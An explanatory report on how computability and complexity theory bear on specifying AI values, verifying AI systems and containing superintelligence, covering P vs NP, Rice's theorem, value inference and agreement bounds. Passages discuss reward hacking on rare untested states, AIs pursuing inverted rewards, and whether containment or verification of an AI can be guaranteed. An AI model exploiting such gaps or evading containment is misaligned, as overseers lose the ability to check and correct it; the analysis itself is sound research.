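# Computational complexity limits on specifying AI values, verifying AI systems and guaranteeing self-modification

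## Background: decidable, tractable and checkable questions

Computability theory studies which questions a computer program can answer at all. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory the answerable questions require. Writers on AI safety have drawn on both fields for three tasks: stating precisely what an AI system should do or value (specification), checking that a given system behaves as stated (verification), and guaranteeing that it will still do so after it rewrites its own code or builds a successor (self-modification).

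All three tasks are part of building Friendly AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it improves itself. The requirement to stay benevolent makes this a problem for logic and complexity theory, because someone would have to establish how a program will behave before it exists.

A much smaller system can illustrate the theory. Suppose a controller in a chemical plant reads 300 on/off signals and responds to each pattern with one action. Its only specification is that it must never open a certain valve.

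Testing every pattern would show whether the controller is safe, but 300 signals with two states each give 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ patterns a second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An engineer who finds one bad pattern can quickly prove the controller unsafe by feeding in those 300 bits and watching the valve open. No known method guarantees a comparably short proof of safety for every safe controller.

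### Measuring cost

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program halts with the correct answer on every instance of it. "Is this controller safe?" is decidable because exhaustive testing can answer it, although that takes too long.

Complexity theorists make "too long" precise by measuring how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input. Grade-school multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while the best known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with a power of n. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* compares gaps of this size to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The class P contains the questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a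 fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Whether the controller opens the valve on one given pattern is a question in P, because running the controller once answers it.

Complexity theorists conventionally treat a problem as feasible if it is solvable in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* traces this convention to proposals by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in 1965, and says it has survived partly because the same problems are in P across a wide range of idealised computers.

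Complexity is a property of a family of instances, not of a single instance. A particular 300-input controller is either safe or unsafe, so either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Complexity theory applies only to methods that must work for every controller, with any number of inputs n.

### Harder and harder questions about the controller

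The first question is whether some input makes the controller go wrong. If the answer is yes, the bad input itself is short evidence of this, and anyone can check it by running the controller once. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. A question can be in NP even if its certificates are hard to find.

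A technique called reduction gives good reason to think that finding bad patterns is hard in general. A reduction quickly translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a given formula true, where the formula is built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". An engineer can turn any such formula into a controller that reads the variables as its input signals, evaluates the formula and opens the valve exactly when the formula is true. The controller has a bad input pattern if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast method for finding bad patterns in controllers would therefore give a fast method for solving SAT.

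In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. They did this by writing out the steps of the certificate-checking machine as one large formula. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. "Some input goes wrong" is therefore NP-complete, as are SAT, route planning for a travelling salesman and many other problems in logistics and graph theory. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all of them.

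The safety engineer wants to confirm the opposite, that no input goes wrong. The same construction shows that this question is complete for coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Exhaustive search takes equally long for both questions, but a "yes" answer to this one has no obvious short certificate because it is a claim about all 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

Some claims about many candidates still have short certificates. A number's prime factorisation, which anyone can check quickly, proves that the number has no factor below some bound. Similarly, if the line to the valve runs through an interlock that needs signal 1 to be on and off at once, a one-line argument proves the controller safe. Every true claim in coNP has a short certificate only if NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide belief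 that they are not.

Now suppose an opponent controls half of the plant's 300 signals. The opponent sets the first signal, the control system sets the second, and they alternate until all 300 have values. Can the system keep the valve shut whatever the opponent does? A program can work this out by playing through every line of the game in turn and reusing the same memory, which takes little memory but exponential time. Questions that need only polynomial memory make up the class PSPACE, and deciding who wins a game of this kind over n rounds is PSPACE-complete. So is the corresponding question for Go on an n × n board, under slightly altered rules. Even a "yes" answer here has no obvious short certificate, because a complete strategy has to cover up to 2¹⁵⁰ sequences of opposing moves.

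Finally, suppose the fixed controller is replaced with a control program that may run for ever and use unlimited memory. No program can correctly determine, for every such control program, whether it ever opens the valve. This follows from Alan Turing's halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always answer that question. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it reads its own text. D loops for ever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. A perfect safety checker would give us H, because for any program and input we can write a control program that runs the program on that input without opening the valve, then opens it if the program finishes.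 Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property, where "semantic" means that the property concerns what a program does and not how its code looks. If the running time is limited, the valve question becomes decidable again, though it may still be intractable.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside the class of questions answerable in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than the exponential-time class, so at least one of these classes must be larger than a class inside it, but they have not proved which. Of the examples above, only the unlimited case has been proved impossible to decide, while the intractability of the fixed controller and the 150-round game remains a conjecture.

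### What a hardness result leaves open

The conjecture this report relies on most is P ≠ NP. Almost all complexity theorists assume it is true, mainly because decades of effort have produced no fast method for any NP-complete problem. The self-referential argument behind D, which settled the halting problem, seems unable to settle whether P equals NP. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that arguments of that type normally also apply to imaginary computers with extra powers, and that P equals NP on some of those computers but not on others.

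Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) surveyed a series of machine-generated results on related problems. On 26 October, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. OpenAI's claimed algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, so it would not settle whether P equals NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

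Even if the refutation stands, checking the plant's controller might still be infeasible. The standard translation of a controller into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each internal component, so a controller with 10,000 components yields more than 10,000 variables. An algorithm whose running time is subexponential in that number can easily need more than 2³⁰⁰ steps. Still, the episode is a reason not to treat conjectured lower bounds as established facts.

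If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the faults in all controllers, but any particular controller may still be easy to check. Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size, and instances that people meet in practice are often much easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several examples. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and theorem proving, and researchers have found exact best tours for travelling-salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities. Larger problems can be solved approximately, and the essay cites a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the optimum.

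Approximation is harder to accept for safety, where the nearest equivalent is a bound on how often the system fails. Such bounds are easy to obtain by random testing. If the controller misbehaves on at least one pattern in a thousand, 10,000 random tests will miss every fault with a probability of at most about one in 22,000. This is average-case reasoning, which assumes that inputs are drawn from a stated distribution and is only as useful as that distribution is close to the inputs the controller will meet. If exactly one pattern out of 2³⁰⁰ opens the valve, random testing will almost certainly never find it. How much this worst case matters depends on who or what picks the inputs. The risk may be acceptable when the signals come from the weather, but not when somebody is looking for the bad pattern. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a similar example in Quicksort, a sorting method that is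 usually fast but that an attacker can make very slow by supplying the worst possible list.

Polynomial time is also only a rough approximation of feasibility. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is too slow to use, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient but would run easily when n is 300. A proof that P = NP therefore might not provide a practical algorithm for NP problems.

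### Sound verifiers, complete verifiers and proofs

A verifier is a procedure that examines a system and either approves it or withholds approval. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, and a complete verifier approves every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that approves nothing is sound. A verifier that runs random tests and approves whenever it finds no fault is complete, because a safe controller passes every test, but it is not sound. Exhaustive testing is both sound and complete, but it takes 2³⁰⁰ runs.

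If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier for controllers with n inputs is both sound and complete, because it would decide a coNP-complete question. For control programs without limits on time and memory, no verifier that always halts is both sound and complete, whether or not P = NP. Neither result rules out a fast, useful verifier that is sound but rejects some safe designs. An engineer whose design is rejected can add the interlock and submit it again. The theorems cover arbitrary controllers, but engineers are free to build ones whose safety is easy to prove. It is much less clear how far that freedom extends to systems produced by training, and trained neural networks have their own hardness results.

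A sound verifier can also check a proof supplied by someone else instead of searching for one. Checking a fully written-out formal proof takes polynomial time, since each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every candidate takes about 2ⁿ attempts, and Aaronson estimates that for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out before the search finished. Gödel saw that a fast method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method exists if and only if P = NP.

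For the plant, the designer could therefore do the hard search and deliver the controller with a proof of its safety, which a verifier with modest computing power could check. A system that designs its own replacement could do the same, though Löb's theorem limits how far it can rely on proofs in its own formal system. But if NP and coNP differ, then in any proof format that a verifier can check quickly, some safe controllers have no short proof for the designer to find.

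Mathematics now has large examples of this arrangement. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the news led Aaronson to write that, for the first time, a proof of P ≠ NP felt to him as if it might not be far off. Both companies also published versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Anthropic wrote in its documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." It added that Lean confirms only the statements in the formal files, and that somebody still has to judge whether those statements capture what the paper claims. The same problem arises at the plant, where a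 correct proof that the controller never opens valve 7 doesn't help if the dangerous valve is number 8.

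## Writing down or learning what people value

A specification of what people value would be much longer than the plant's specification, which names one valve. An engineer who has named the wrong valve can fix the mistake by changing a single digit, but nobody has a correct specification of human values to compare a draft with. Aaronson has remarked that AI safety still lacks a formal statement of its goal.

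Specifying values for an AI system can be difficult in four separate ways. A description of values has a length in bits. Inferring values from what people do takes data. People and machines that start with different information must exchange messages before they agree. A system that already has a complete statement of values must still compute which action best satisfies that statement. A task can be easy by one of these measures and extremely hard by another. For example, "Visit every city by the shortest route" is a very short instruction that is NP-hard to carry out, while a phone book is long but easy to use.

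### The length of a description

Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis holds that no short statement captures everything people care about. It is a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Fewer than 2ᵏ programs are shorter than k bits, so programs much shorter than a million bits can output only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns a function that ranks possible futures as people would, and he expects its shortest program to be long.

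Most of the evidence comes from short statements of human values that turn out to fail. An AI told to maximise happiness would have reason to drug everybody. One that identifies happiness by smiling faces could fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiles. Each correction makes the instruction longer, and Yudkowsky adds that leaving out a single value can spoil the outcome even if the others are included. For example, a future that satisfied every human value except the dislike of repetition might consist of one excellent moment replayed forever.

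The thesis probably cannot be proved. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal theory can prove lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity only up to some fixed constant, however complex the objects are. Upper bounds are easier to find. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which limits the inborn part of human values to less than 800 megabytes. Upbringing and culture add more, but a person has to store it all in a brain with roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, which at a few bits each hold less than 10¹⁵ bits. A full description of human values may therefore be far too long for a philosopher's formula and still fit on a rack of hard drives, but nobody knows which bits it should contain.

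*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), a short conference paper by Robin Young of the University of Cambridge, makes the stronger claim that information theory shows any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like "harm" to be necessarily incomplete. A counting argument does give such a result for arbitrary concepts. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, and a concept that classes each one as harmful or harmless independently of the others takes 2³⁰⁰ bits to specify. But harm can't be a concept of that kind, because people learn to apply it from a finite upbringing. If "ambiguous" instead means that the right verdict depends on facts the specification leaves out, then the specification is incomplete almost by definition.

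An incomplete specification can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. The rule about the valve prevents one kind of harm without defining harm. Young proposes a similar remedy, physically enforced safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, also known at the time as collective volition, as a way to avoid listing human values. It directs a powerful optimisation process to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then to act where those wishes agree. The instruction can be short even if human values are complex, because it refers to the brains that contain them. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, values may need only a short program if the program can take humanity as an input. The process needs a great deal of observation and computation,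 because it has to predict how billions of people would change under conditions that none of them has experienced.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that this prediction would give one answer. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky's proposal allowed for this, since the process would not create a superintelligent mind if it found no reliable answer. Hibbard replied that this would not stop other groups from building one by other means. He also objected to a "final" state of the human future, and preferred continuing interaction between people and the machine to a volition computed once in advance.

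Another of Hibbard's objections concerned how the process would recognise what people want. Yudkowsky had used the smiley-face example against proposals like Hibbard's, which based an AI's values on expressions of human happiness. But Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky, in the same document, assumed his own system could recognise human screams. Hibbard thought any real superintelligence would distinguish people from drawings at least as well as people do.

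Language models have largely proved him right about recognition. A current model can explain why drugging everybody is a bad way to make them happy, and can do the same for thousands of cases that no programmer listed. Training on human text has evidently put much of the information about human values into the model's weights. If so, the remaining description might be short, because it only has to point to what the model already represents.

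The standard reply is that a system can encode values without being guided by them. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand well what the victim cares about. A model that can predict what a kind person would do can also predict what a cruel one would do, because its training data describes both. Something in the system's design or training has to make its behaviour depend on the right representation. Hibbard had made a related objection to Yudkowsky's scheme, which relied on a mature superintelligence to discover human values but did not specify what values would drive its development up to that point.

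Language models weaken the argument that human values are too long to write down, but they leave open how to pick out the right representation of those values. This is hard because several candidates fit the same evidence. For example, "what people approve of when asked" and "what people would approve of if they understood the consequences" give the same answer in most training examples.

### Inferring values from behaviour

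Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even an observer who sees everything a person does can't work out what the person wants without assuming in advance how rational the person is.

Let R be a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and let p be a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to recover both R and p. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. In one explanation, tea has a reward of 1 and coffee 0, and a rational planner picks the highest reward. In another, tea has a reward of −1 and coffee 0, and an anti-rational planner picks the lowest. Both explanations produce the same choices, even though in the second the person hates tea and always chooses badly.

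The same trick works for any reward function and any set of choices. An anti-rational planner with reward −R does whatever a rational planner with reward R does, including in situations nobody has observed yet. So neither more data nor more computing power can tell the two apart.

Scientists usually choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. That rule barely helps here, because the two explanations differ in Kolmogorov complexity by at most a few bits. It takes one minus sign to turn R into −R, and one more to turn a procedure that maximises into one that minimises.

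Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem goes further by comparing the complexity of different explanations of a person's behaviour. Let π be the person's complete behaviour. Any planner and reward that together produce π amount to a program for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But three bad explanations are within a constant of that minimum complexity. The first has a rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. The second has an anti-rational planner and the negative of that reward. The third has a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere. A reasonable explanation has to contain more information, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes. A simplicity prior therefore tends to favour the bad explanations.

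The choice matters a great deal if an AI acts on the result. If the AI adopts −R, it works to bring about what the person likes least. If it adopts the reward for doing whatever π does, it helps an addict stay addicted.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. Current training methods already rely on some. A common way to train a reward model from human comparisons assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), where R is the reward, so they usually pick the better answer. Raters whose reward was −R and who usually picked the worse answer would produce the same data. The comparisons therefore can't confirm that raters usually pick the better answer, though this is very plausible.

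Choosing between the rational and the anti-rational planner takes one bit, and nobody seriously doubts which to choose. Ruling out the explanations that treat every mistake as intended requires more assumptions, such as that people who say "oops" have usually done something they didn't mean to do. People evidently share enough of these assumptions to understand one another. A system trained on human writing can learn many of them too, because people often write about regret, temptation and error.

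Another reply is that an observer could study the person's brain as well as their behaviour. Two planners that produce the same behaviour can work very differently inside, and neuroscience might show which one resembles the brain. The theorem assumes the observer lacks this evidence. Even with it, somebody would still have to decide which parts of the brain count as the person's goals and which as the machinery that pursues them, and a craving could plausibly go in either group. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it does not show that machines cannot learn them at all.

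### Communicating until everyone agrees

People can also tell a machine what they want, and the machine can answer. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how many bits such a conversation needs if everyone is honest, fully rational and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi calls the goal ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement.

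There are M objectives, such as honesty and privacy, and N agents, counting both people and AI systems. Objective j is a function fⱼ that gives each of the D possible states of its task a score from 0 to 1. Each agent has its own prior, or starting probabilities for the states, and private information that rules some states out. The agents agree on an objective when any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The quantity ν measures how far apart the priors are and is zero if all the agents share one.

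All the agents use the same fⱼ and disagree only about which state they are in. The model therefore covers differences in values only if the state includes facts about what people want, such as each rater's private opinion of an answer.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors the agents need at least the following numbers of bits, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

| Methods of communication covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
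|---|---|
| All | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) |
| "Smooth" methods, which end with the agents' beliefs less than about half as far apart as ν | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) |
| Methods that first construct a common prior in a prescribed way, and in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor | Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) |

The smooth case adds little to the first bound. Since ν is at most 1, it can at most double that bound when ε is one half or less, and Ω ignores factors of two. The bound with D is much larger because D grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a state, but it applies only to a restricted family of methods, and only when the agents' initial information has a particular structure.

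With 100 agents, a tolerance of 0.01, five objectives and the unknown constant set to 1, the general bound is about 330,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes. With 1,000 objectives, it is about 8 megabytes. If all eight billion people also take part, the N² term raises it to about 4 × 10²³ bits.

In an earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the proof of the general bound uses a simple example. Each agent privately holds a random whole number from a range of size 2ⁿ, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If one of two agents sends only t bits about its number, the other can distinguish at most 2ᵗ cases, and the chance that their expectations fall within ε of each other is at most a constant times ε2ᵗ. So t must be at least about log₂(1/ε), which is about five bits when ε is 0.01. Nayebi then multiplies this by the number of pairs of agents,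 N(N − 1)/2, and by M.

Multiplying the bits one pair needs by the number of pairs overcounts, because one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's framework the agents broadcast their messages. Suppose each of 100 agents broadcasts the first six binary digits of its position in the range, and everyone assumes the midpoint for the remaining digits. Any two agents' expectations then differ only because each knows its own remaining digits, and the difference is at most 1/128. All 4,950 pairs agree to within 0.01 after 600 bits, whereas counting five bits per pair gives nearly 25,000. The ratio of the second count to the first grows in proportion to N, the number of agents. Private messages don't restore the N² term either, because a coordinator can collect everyone's digits and send back the total.

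The framework also requires scores between 0 and 1, but with N agents the example's scores run up to N/2. Dividing by N/2 fixes this but reduces each agent's influence on the score to at most 1/N. After this rescaling, 100 agents with a tolerance of 0.01 agree before anyone sends a message. The example therefore doesn't establish that N² bits are needed, though some other example might. Even the unscaled example needs only about 5 × 10¹³ bits, or six terabytes, for eight billion people and 1,000 objectives using the broadcasting method.

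The factor M is better justified, because the random numbers for different objectives are unrelated. Bits used for one objective therefore don't help with another. The paper's main conclusion, that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, depends on this factor. The lower bound grows exponentially if M does, and Nayebi gives the example of a separate objective for every state of the world. A world with 300 yes-or-no facts would then have 2³⁰⁰ objectives.

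The theorem doesn't show that human values are like this. A brain that stores fewer than 10¹⁵ bits cannot hold 2³⁰⁰ unrelated opinions, so most of its judgments about particular states must follow from a much smaller amount of information. Agents with unlimited computing power could be given that information and work out the rest. A person couldn't dictate 10¹⁵ bits, because at the speed of speech, roughly 40 bits a second, it would take almost 800,000 years. But much of the information could come from existing text. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about 17 bits per token, already contains 5 × 10¹⁴ bits of text that people wrote for other reasons. If that text contains the right information, it doesn't have to be collected by asking human raters new questions.

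In the body of the paper, Nayebi states the conclusion more carefully, as a claim about an "exponentially large or high-entropy set of human values". That version follows from the theorem. His advice based on it, to agree on a short list of objectives first, is also reasonable. In a follow-up paper, he proposes such a list for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.

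The amount of communication needed also depends on whether the agents start with a common prior. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents who do can, with high probability, agree on one quantity to within ε after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For ε = 0.01, that is around 10,000 bits. Nayebi drops the common prior because people and AI systems can't be expected to share one, and his general method then needs on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The term containing D counts the messages needed to construct the missing prior.

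Nayebi gives an example with two agents, limited computing power and one objective in which the number of steps far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This figure comes from an upper bound, so it shows that the method he analyses could be extremely slow but does not rule out a faster one.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for one family of methods, in which agents learn about each other's priors by drawing random samples. If two priors differ only on a state with probability around e⁻ᴰ, the agents need on the order of eᴰ samples to find it. He concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that there will always be some states where an AI earns a high score for bad behaviour. The proof shows that random sampling misses rare states, but not that an AI will find and exploit them, or that methods which use the structure of the problem will miss them too. Nayebi recommends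 concentrating testing on the states where failure would do the most damage.

### Computing what the values require

Suppose a machine has a correct statement of what to value. Jakob Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines how much computation it would need to act on that statement. He takes problems from the three main traditions in moral philosophy: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. He finds that most of the problems in each tradition are intractable.

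A consequentialist relief agency that must choose the most beneficial set of projects within a fixed budget faces the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Its task is harder still if it must also infer the state of the world from incomplete evidence. Stenseke cites a 1998 proof by Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi that even approximating the most probable explanation in a standard kind of probabilistic model is NP-hard. Following rules can take much less computation. "Do not open the valve" requires one check per action. "Do nothing that will lead to a death" is also worded as a rule, but applying it requires predicting consequences, which can take far more computation. A virtuous agent learns from experience, so it needs enough examples to generalise well.

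These are worst-case results about finding the best action or the exact answer. The relief agency can get within 1% of the greatest possible benefit in polynomial time, because the knapsack problem happens to have good approximations. People also act without first solving NP-hard problems exactly, and Stenseke argues that human morality must itself rely on methods that a brain has the resources to run. Matching careful human judgement is therefore an easier target for a machine than satisfying a moral theory exactly.

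*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) examines whether an AI system can follow all the principles in its "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language that guides its training. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. The problem is to decide whether at least one choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. It is NP-hard because any 3-SAT formula can be translated into it, with each true/false variable becoming a term and each clause a constraint. It is also in NP, since a satisfying choice of meanings can be checked in polynomial time, so it is NP-complete.

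The proof is correct and simple. Young describes the result as a barrier to an AI's verifying that it has correctly interpreted its rules, but the theorem is about whether a consistent interpretation exists. A system that already has an interpretation can check it against every constraint in polynomial time. That check cannot show whether the interpretation is the one the constitution's drafters had in mind, because the model does not include their intentions.

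The result doesn't support Young's further inference that a system which quickly answers a complex question about its principles cannot have verified them completely. It limits methods that must work for every constitution, but a company has one particular constitution and can check its consistency once, before anyone asks a question. Young argues that we can't rely on typical cases being easy, because attackers look for the inputs on which a check fails. But people who attack a deployed model write its prompts and don't usually write its constitution, so they can make an individual case confusing without making the principles themselves hard to reconcile.

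Young's example is an easy case. "Helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Providing what users request is incompatible with not recording conversations, because good answers need the conversation history. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Each constraint involves only two terms, and problems made entirely of such constraints can be solved in polynomial time. These two constraints also have the form that Young recommends for future constitutions, in which one choice forces the next.

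Five of the eight combinations in this example satisfy both constraints, and each meaning of every term appears in at least one of them. So the principles are consistent, but their consistency doesn't determine whether the system may record a conversation. Young conjectures that deciding whether all valid interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety is harder in general than checking consistency. Two conflicting valid interpretations are enough to prove disagreement, and he suggests that the system should then stop and ask a person which one was meant.

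## Deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe

Once people agree what a rule means, they must still check that a given program follows it. Suppose the rule is that the program must never open a certain valve, as in the chemical plant example. A perfect checker would read the code of any program and report correctly whether it ever breaks the rule. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no such checker can exist. The theorem alone does not show that guaranteeing the safety of an advanced AI is impossible, though several authors have drawn that conclusion from results of this kind.

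### Rice's theorem and its proof

The theorem covers every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. "Never opens the valve" is semantic if we count commands to the valve as part of a program's output. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic, and a checker can decide it by counting the lines. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, concludes that no fully general procedure can tell whether code is free of bugs.

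In the plant example, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will open the valve. For any program M and input x, we can write a program W that simulates M on x without letting M touch the valve, then opens the valve if the simulation finishes. W is unsafe if and only if M halts on x, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The general proof replaces the valve with an arbitrary semantic property. Let Loop be a program that runs forever and does nothing. If Loop lacks the property, we can choose a program G that has it and write a new program that simulates M on x and then behaves like G. The new program has the property if M halts on x, and otherwise it runs forever like Loop and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem. If Loop has the property, the same argument works with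 a G that lacks it. The valve is an example of this second case, because Loop is safe and G can be any program that opens the valve.

Detecting unsafe programs is easier than confirming safe ones. If W is unsafe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the valve open. But if the valve is still shut after a year, W may be safe or M may need more time.

### Arguments that nobody can prove an AI safe

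In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, sketched a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly, but the sketch turned out not to be solid. Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a related result about predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess each bit before it arrives.

For any predictor p, we can write a program that outputs the opposite of whatever p guesses next. p gets every term of the resulting sequence wrong, and the program is only slightly longer than p. A predictor that learns every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n itself. If a formal theory could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some particular predictor is this good, a short program could search the theory's proofs and print the first such predictor it found. That program needs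 only about log n bits to store n, so for large n the predictor's complexity would be far below n, which is a contradiction. Beyond some level of ability, then, predictors exist but the theory can't prove that any particular one reaches that level.

Legg's theorem limits proofs of ability, but many proofs of safety don't require proving ability. An engineer can connect a predictor of unknown ability to a plant through an interlock and prove that the plant's valve stays shut. A proof can also assume that the system predicts well and show that it is then safe. The theorem matters more if "friendly" means reliably bringing about good results, because proving that a system is friendly would then involve proving some competence.

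Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting argument directly to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). Their construction is W with "harm humans" in place of "open the valve". A program that could decide whether any given program harms people would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. They infer that no procedure can contain a superintelligence, since the procedure would first have to decide which programs are harmful. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can recognise superintelligence in an arbitrary machine.

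The proof about harm is correct, but containment doesn't require classifying every program correctly. A guard who refuses to run any program he doesn't understand will stop every harmful program, along with many harmless ones. The theorem shows only that a guard who always reaches a verdict and never runs a harmful program must sometimes refuse a harmless one. It doesn't settle whether such a guard would let any useful superintelligence run.

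Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes the use of Rice's theorem for such a wide range of traits in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). Fox builds a separate formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a trait is decidable. For example, if "contained" means having no network connection, a technician can check it by looking at the machine. A perfect checker for harm is still impossible, because the argument with W relies only on the halting problem.

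Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023) sorts many such results into five groups by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Rice's theorem belongs to the first group. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibilities rule out 100% guarantees of security, though they warn that some of the theorems don't apply widely because they are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions. Their conclusion is too strong for Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that gives correct verdicts on all programs but doesn't rule out a complete proof that a particular program meets its specification.

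### Engineers choose their programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made a similar point in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Everyone can see what this program will do, although the argument about arbitrary programs might seem to make it unpredictable. Engineers study particular programs, and they have formally verified some large ones, including an operating system. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems all the time, although no procedure can decide every mathematical statement.

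*Design Implement and Verify*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example of a program whose correctness depends on the halting problem. The program is meant to add two whole numbers, *a* and *b*. It runs a Turing machine *T* for *a* steps, then returns *a* + *b* − 1 if *T* has halted and *a* + *b* otherwise. It therefore adds correctly for all inputs if and only if *T* never halts. Nobody would write a calculator this way, and a designer needs only one program that adds, not a procedure for deciding whether any given program does.

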